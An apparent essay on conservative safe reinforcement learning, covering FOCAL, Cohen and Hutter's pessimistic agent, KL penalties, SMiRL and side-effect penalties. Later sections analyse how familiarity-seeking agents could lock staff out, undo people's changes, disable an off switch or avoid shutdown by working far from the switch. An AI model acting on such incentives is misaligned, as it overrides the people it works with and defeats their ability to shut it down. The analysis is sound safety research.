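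A classifier for unsafe actions needs examples of failure. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (2023) added a million random transitions to a million from a learning agent, because the agent's failures were too similar to one another. It then kept only the last 100 steps before each violation. Such a log is good for learning what to avoid, but its states are bad ones to return to. A careful operator's log has the opposite problem, since it contains few failures to learn from.

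### Separate safety constraints

Many methods learn a second value function for cost and limit the expected total. Because the limit applies to an average, a policy can meet it and still have a very unsafe episode. With a limit of 10 per episode, for example, nine episodes with no cost and one with a cost of 100 just meet it. *Constraints Penalized Q-learning* also treats actions outside the data as unsafe. This guards against unknown dangers, but it means that stopping on the hard shoulder counts as unsafe if the data doesn't include it. On the tempting logs, the method exceeded the cost limit on four of six tasks.

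FOCAL, the method Keswani and colleagues propose, estimates $V_h^*$ from the log instead. It trains the policy to increase reward in states it estimates to be safe and to reduce the predicted violation in the others. FOCAL and FISOR, an earlier method that divides states in the same way, both had average costs below the limit on all 26 DSRL tasks. But these are averages over episodes, so they don't show that the policies avoided every violation. On the tempting logs, FISOR's cost reached 2.5 times the limit on a task in which a simulated drone has to fly fast.

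Learning $V_h^*$ also requires a discount, which can hide distant harm. FOCAL sets $h=-1$ in states with no cost and $h=25$ in states with a cost. If a violation is certain to happen in $n$ steps, its update rule gives a value of

$$26\gamma^n-1$$

With $\gamma=0.99$, this is negative for $n \ge 325$, so the method would classify a state as safe even though harm is inevitable. The estimate is much more reliable near a violation, provided that the log contains enough similar cases.

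After deployment, FOCAL generates several candidate actions (16 in one set of tests), discards those it predicts to be unsafe, and takes the most rewarding of the rest. If it predicts that all are unsafe, it takes the one with the lowest predicted violation. The candidates come from a generator trained to stay close to logged actions, and FOCAL makes them less varied as the estimated danger rises. If the car is on the hard shoulder, where the log has no examples, all the candidates may keep it driving.

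## What a preference for familiar states would lead an advanced agent to do

The running robots in D4RL observe only their own bodies, so moving their bodies is the only way they can return to familiar states. An agent that also observes the people and objects around it, and plans many steps ahead, can instead change its surroundings until they match its data.

### Caution without a list of dangers

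The case for giving a capable agent a preference for familiar states rests on three premises. Designers can't list every way the agent might cause a disaster. The worst disasters have never happened, so they are missing from its experience. And a program can detect that something is new without knowing whether it is dangerous. If all three are true, an agent that avoids the unfamiliar will also avoid disasters that nobody listed.

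Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, prove a formal version of this idea. Their idealised agent has a large set of world-models, each of which predicts observations and rewards from the whole history so far, and it updates the weight on each model by Bayes' rule. It selects the most probable models until they make up a fraction $\beta$ of the total weight, then follows the policy with the highest worst-case value across those models. A mentor, such as a person, can act in its place. The agent is more likely to hand over control when the mentor might earn more reward, and it always does so if its own worst-case value is zero.

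Let $E$ be an event that has never happened. It can be anything that a program within set limits on time and memory can recognise from the history and the latest action. The probability that the agent never causes $E$ for the first time is at least

$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}$$

$w(\mu)$ is the initial weight on the true world-model $\mu$. The constant $c_E$ is the relative weight of a rival model that matches $\mu$ until $E$ happens and predicts zero reward from then on. Observations can't rule out the rival model before $E$ happens. If $\beta$ is high enough to include it, any action that causes $E$ has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses another action or calls the mentor. The rival model works like MOReL's HALT penalty, except that it covers events nobody has described.

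Cohen and Hutter prove that, despite this caution, the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it calls the mentor falls towards zero.

However, $\beta$ may have to be extremely close to 1. Suppose that a world-model's weight halves with each extra bit of program, that describing $E$ takes 20 bits, and that $w(\mu)$ is 0.1. A 99% guarantee then requires $\beta$ to be within about one part in a billion of 1. Cohen and Hutter reply that a long initial period under the mentor would raise $w(\mu)$. The agent is also intractable unless its set of models is very simple, and the proof assumes that this set contains the true world-model.

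The guarantee covers only events that the agent's own action triggers. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor picks heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, and heads earns more. Whatever the value of $\beta$, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, so an observer eventually becomes 99% certain that the choices aren't those of a fair coin. This would rarely have happened with the mentor alone. With a high $\beta$, the theorem implies that the agent probably doesn't make the choice that brings the observer to 99%, so the mentor usually does. The agent can therefore bring an unprecedented event within one step of happening, and the mentor can then trigger it.

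### Staying close to a trusted policy

An easier way to make an agent cautious is to keep its actions close to those of a trusted policy. Developers of language models commonly do this during reinforcement learning by penalising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from a base policy, a model trained to predict text that people wrote. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this gives little protection in new situations.

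Their argument is that a careful imitator has no record of how people act in situations they have never faced, so it must give some probability to actions they would never take. It should be especially slow to rule out simple behaviours, because a good predictor favours simple explanations. Reinforcement learning can then amplify one of these behaviours. If the base policy gives it a probability of 1 in 1,000, switching to it adds about 6.9 nats of KL divergence. Once the behaviour is part of the history, the base policy predicts more of it, so continuing adds almost nothing. The same thing happened at the fork, where one unusual choice carried a small penalty and every later action looked ordinary.

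Cohen and colleagues prove a version of this for an ideal Bayesian imitator. After any unprecedented event $E$, some policy earns almost the highest possible reward at a total KL cost, in bits, of less than

$$K(U)+K(E)+K(v\,\xi)+d$$

$K$ of an object is the length of the shortest program that computes it, $U$ is the reward function, $v$ is the value the policy must beat, $\xi$ is the probability the imitator gives to the history so far, and $d$ is a small constant. The amount of training data doesn't appear in the formula. More data makes the remaining unprecedented events harder to describe, but the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

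Another experiment tested the idea on Mixtral, an open language model. The agent played a teacher in a conversation, Mixtral played the student, and a separate model rewarded the teacher for positive sentiment in the student's replies. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens (short pieces of text), and the agent had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats. With 20 nats, the agent used much of the budget early and then said nothing. The student also fell silent, and each empty reply received a neutral reward of 0.5. With 10 nats, the teacher was silent less consistently. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred the unmodified model's conversations to those of the 10-nat agent 85% of the time, and to those of the 20-nat agent 89% of the time.

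A budget of 10 nats is only 0.04 per token, but it lets the agent adopt a behaviour that the base model would show in one conversation in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher repeatedly ignores a student in even that share of real conversations. The teacher was silent at least as often in longer conversations with the same total budget, so the total divergence matters more than the average per token. The experiment supports the claim that an agent can amplify simple behaviours with little divergence from the base model, but it doesn't test whether high-reward behaviour is generally simple.

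The remedy from Cohen and colleagues again relies on a mentor. The imitator keeps several plausible models of the trusted policy, gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns, and asks the mentor for help with the remaining probability. With high probability, staying close to this imitator is at least as strict as staying close to the trusted policy. The principle becomes "Don't do anything I mightn't do". They had no tractable version to test.

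### Three kinds of familiarity

Adding a penalty for unfamiliar situations to a KL penalty changes what the agent gains from altering its surroundings. The extra penalty may seem a natural fix because the KL penalty's weakness appears in those situations.

Suppose an office robot's log shows desks in rows, and one day the staff push the desks together. The robot never moves a desk in the log.

| Preference | What the agent gains by moving the desks back |
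|---|---|
| Taking familiar actions | Nothing, and moving desks is itself an unfamiliar action |
| Being in familiar states | A familiar room, though it could also leave for another room |
| Keeping the world familiar | A familiar world, which it can't get by leaving |

CQL's action penalty belongs in the first row because it scores an action regardless of its effect on the room. SDC, OSR, SCAS and DASP steer the agent toward familiar states, but they correct one step at a time, and their benchmarks contain nothing like a desk to move. The incentive becomes strong when rewards for familiarity add up over a long horizon.

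Suppose the agent receives a penalty of 1 for every step in an unfamiliar room, with $\gamma=0.99$. Once the staff have moved the desks, leaving them there gives a total discounted penalty of 100, while moving them back in ten steps gives about 9.6. The agent also gains by preventing the change. If the staff have a 1% chance of moving the desks at each step and would never move them back, the expected total penalty is about 50 while the desks are still in place. The agent does better by locking the staff out if doing so adds a smaller penalty than that.

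### What surprise-minimising agents did

*SMiRL* tests this kind of objective directly. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, trained agents whose only reward was the log-probability of each new state under a density model fitted to the states seen so far in the episode:

$$r(s_t)=\log p_{\theta_{t-1}}(s_t)$$

They chose environments that change even if the agent does nothing useful.

| Environment | What disturbs it | What the agent did |
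|---|---|---|
| Tetris | New blocks keep falling | Cleared rows and stopped losing after 3,000 rounds of training |
| Doom, a shooting game | Enemies throw fireballs | Dodged them |
| Haunted house, a maze | Enemies chase the agent | Searched for the doors to a safe room |
| Humanoid near a cliff | It starts out sliding towards the edge | Braced itself against the ground |
| Humanoid on a pedestal | Random forces and thrown objects | Stayed on top |

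In Tetris, the agent that preferred predictable states matched one trained on the game's true reward. Agents rewarded for novelty did worse as training went on, and they learned to jump off the cliff and the pedestal. These results are good evidence that a preference for predictable states can produce useful behaviour without a task reward. In the haunted house, the agent needed an extra exploration bonus to find the safe room. With the bonus, it accepted more surprise early on while it looked for the doors, in exchange for less surprise later. An agent that only avoided unfamiliar states at each step would not have done this.

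The Tetris agent also reshaped its surroundings to match data it had been given. Berseth and colleagues started the density model with a picture of a board, either a box or a checkerboard pattern, and the agent arranged its blocks to reproduce it. This is harmless in Tetris because nobody else uses the board. The paper's general example is a robot that builds a shelter to escape changing weather, a modest form of controlling the environment to keep it predictable. None of the tests included people whose changes the agent could undo.

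SMiRL's agent can also get used to a new place, because its density model keeps learning. For an agent with a fixed log, a permanent change in the world stays unfamiliar.

### Undoing and preventing change

Research on side effects has studied the same incentive in agents penalized for changing their environment. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) describes a small grid world where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person, who eats it. The agent can reach its goal square just as quickly without touching the dish. When penalized for losing options that were available in the starting state, the agent took the dish off the belt, because eating the sushi is irreversible and the penalty applied no matter who caused the change.

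Comparing the current state with a world in which the agent had done nothing removes that incentive but creates an incentive for the agent to undo its own work. In a second grid world, a vase is about to fall off a belt and break, and the agent earns a reward for rescuing it. Several versions of the penalty led the agent to rescue the vase, collect the reward and put the vase back on the belt, because it would have broken in the comparison world. A penalty for unfamiliar states could similarly lead a robot rewarded for installing a new machine to remove it after collecting the reward, because removing it makes the room familiar again.

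Krakovna and colleagues avoided both problems by comparing the result of each step with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing at that step alone, and by predicting delayed effects. This method needs a sensible definition of "doing nothing". If the agent is driving on a winding road, doing nothing leads to a crash that would spill a passenger's coffee anyway, so the penalty would ignore spilt coffee.

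Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, give a formal definition. Let $\pi'$ be a default policy such as doing nothing, and let $W_\pi(s_0)$ be the total auxiliary reward that policy $\pi$ collects from the starting state when the task reward is zero. An interference incentive exists if some policy $\pi$ satisfies

$$W_\pi(s_0)>W_{\pi'}(s_0)$$

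"Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks" proposes an auxiliary reward that measures how easily the agent could complete possible future tasks. The reward ignores any loss of this ability that would also have happened under the default policy, and the paper proves that this removes the interference incentive in deterministic environments.

By this definition, state correction is itself interference. Take $\log d_D(s)$, the log-density of the data, as the auxiliary reward. A robot that rights itself after a push collects more of it than one that does nothing, and so does a robot that moves the desks back. A designer could penalise only the unfamiliarity that the agent's own action adds:

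$$\max\big(0,\ \log d_D(s'_{\text{nothing}})-\log d_D(s')\big)$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $s'_{\text{nothing}}$ is the one that doing nothing would have led to. The robot then gains nothing by moving the desks, but it also gains nothing by righting itself, since the push was not its doing. To keep the recovery without the interference, the designer has to decide which variables belong to the agent, such as its joints and balance, and reward familiarity only in those. That is easy for a running robot. It is much harder for an agent that works through other people's files, accounts or machines.

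### Being switched off

Logs usually contain no data from after shutdown, because recording stops when the agent does. If training treats the time after shutdown as a permanent unfamiliar state, a penalty of 1 per step gives shutdown a total discounted penalty of 100 at $\gamma=0.99$, which is as bad as the worst possible future. MOReL's HALT state would have the same effect if the model classified shutdown as unknown. If training instead treats shutdown as the end of the episode, the result depends on the sign of the reward, as with MC-ETM's halt. An agent that receives only penalties then has no reason to resist shutdown, while one that receives a reward of 1 for every familiar step loses up to 100 by being shut down.

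Disabling an off switch is unfamiliar too, which provides some protection. The protection is strongest if the disabled switch remains visible, because the agent is then penalized at every step. But an agent can also avoid shutdown by familiar means, such as working in a part of the building far from the switch. Cohen and Hutter's theorem has a similar gap, because it covers the event "the agent evades shutdown" only as long as that has never happened. If the mentor once postponed a shutdown to finish a job, the theorem no longer covers postponing.

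In a test from the 2018 paper by Krakovna and colleagues, an agent could disable an off switch that would otherwise end the episode before the agent reached its goal. When the penalty was measured from the starting state, the agent never disabled the switch, probably because doing so was irreversible. When the penalty was measured against doing nothing, the agent disabled the switch if only lost options were penalized, but not if gained options were penalized too. This suggests that a preference for the way things were can protect an off switch. But because shutdown ended the episode, the agent was never penalized for being off.

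Adding shutdowns to the log would make them familiar, but an agent that seeks dense states may then switch itself off. If the log records a robot as switched off for eight hours a day, being off is probably the densest state in the data. DASP caps the density score, which would reduce the incentive to switch off.

### The dark room

Doing nothing can be very predictable, and an agent switching itself off would be an extreme case of this general problem. The hopper that stood still under a strict density threshold is a small example. Neuroscientists and philosophers have debated the same problem with the free-energy principle, Karl Friston's theory that living things act to minimise surprise. Critics ask why animals don't find a dark, quiet room and stay there.

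Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012) present the objection and the reply as a conversation in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*. Friston answers that surprise depends on an animal's model of its sensations. An animal whose model predicts a rich, changing world would find a dark room surprising and leave, while cave-dwelling animals, whose models fit the dark, stay.

In *The Dark Room Problem*, Sun and Firestone object that an agent in a dark room can also predict its own growing hunger, so hunger gives it no reason to leave. They add that predictions such as "I don't linger in dark rooms" are either false or can explain any behaviour. Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, in *Controlled Optimism*, reply that an agent holds some predictions, such as those about the body's needs, so confidently that they work as goals. Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020), in *Curious Inferences*,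 argue that reducing prediction error in the long term requires curious actions, which would take the agent out of the room.

Friston's reply is easier to test for an agent with a fixed log, because the log determines what counts as surprising. A robot trained on a log of a busy kitchen would find an empty, dark room unfamiliar. But the reply works only for dark rooms that are missing from the log. Suppose the robot stands idle for 40% of its log and spends 1% in each of 60 other states. The average log-density is −0.92 if it always stands idle and −3.13 if it divides its time as the log does, so an agent that maximises density would stand idle forever.

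A penalty on the difference between visitation distributions, such as OptiDICE's, avoids this. The KL divergence from the log is 0.92 for the idle robot and zero for a robot that divides its time as in the log, so the penalty favours a normal working day. But if the state includes the kitchen staff, the penalty also favours keeping their movements the same as in the log, and a new cook or a changed menu would count as a deviation to correct.
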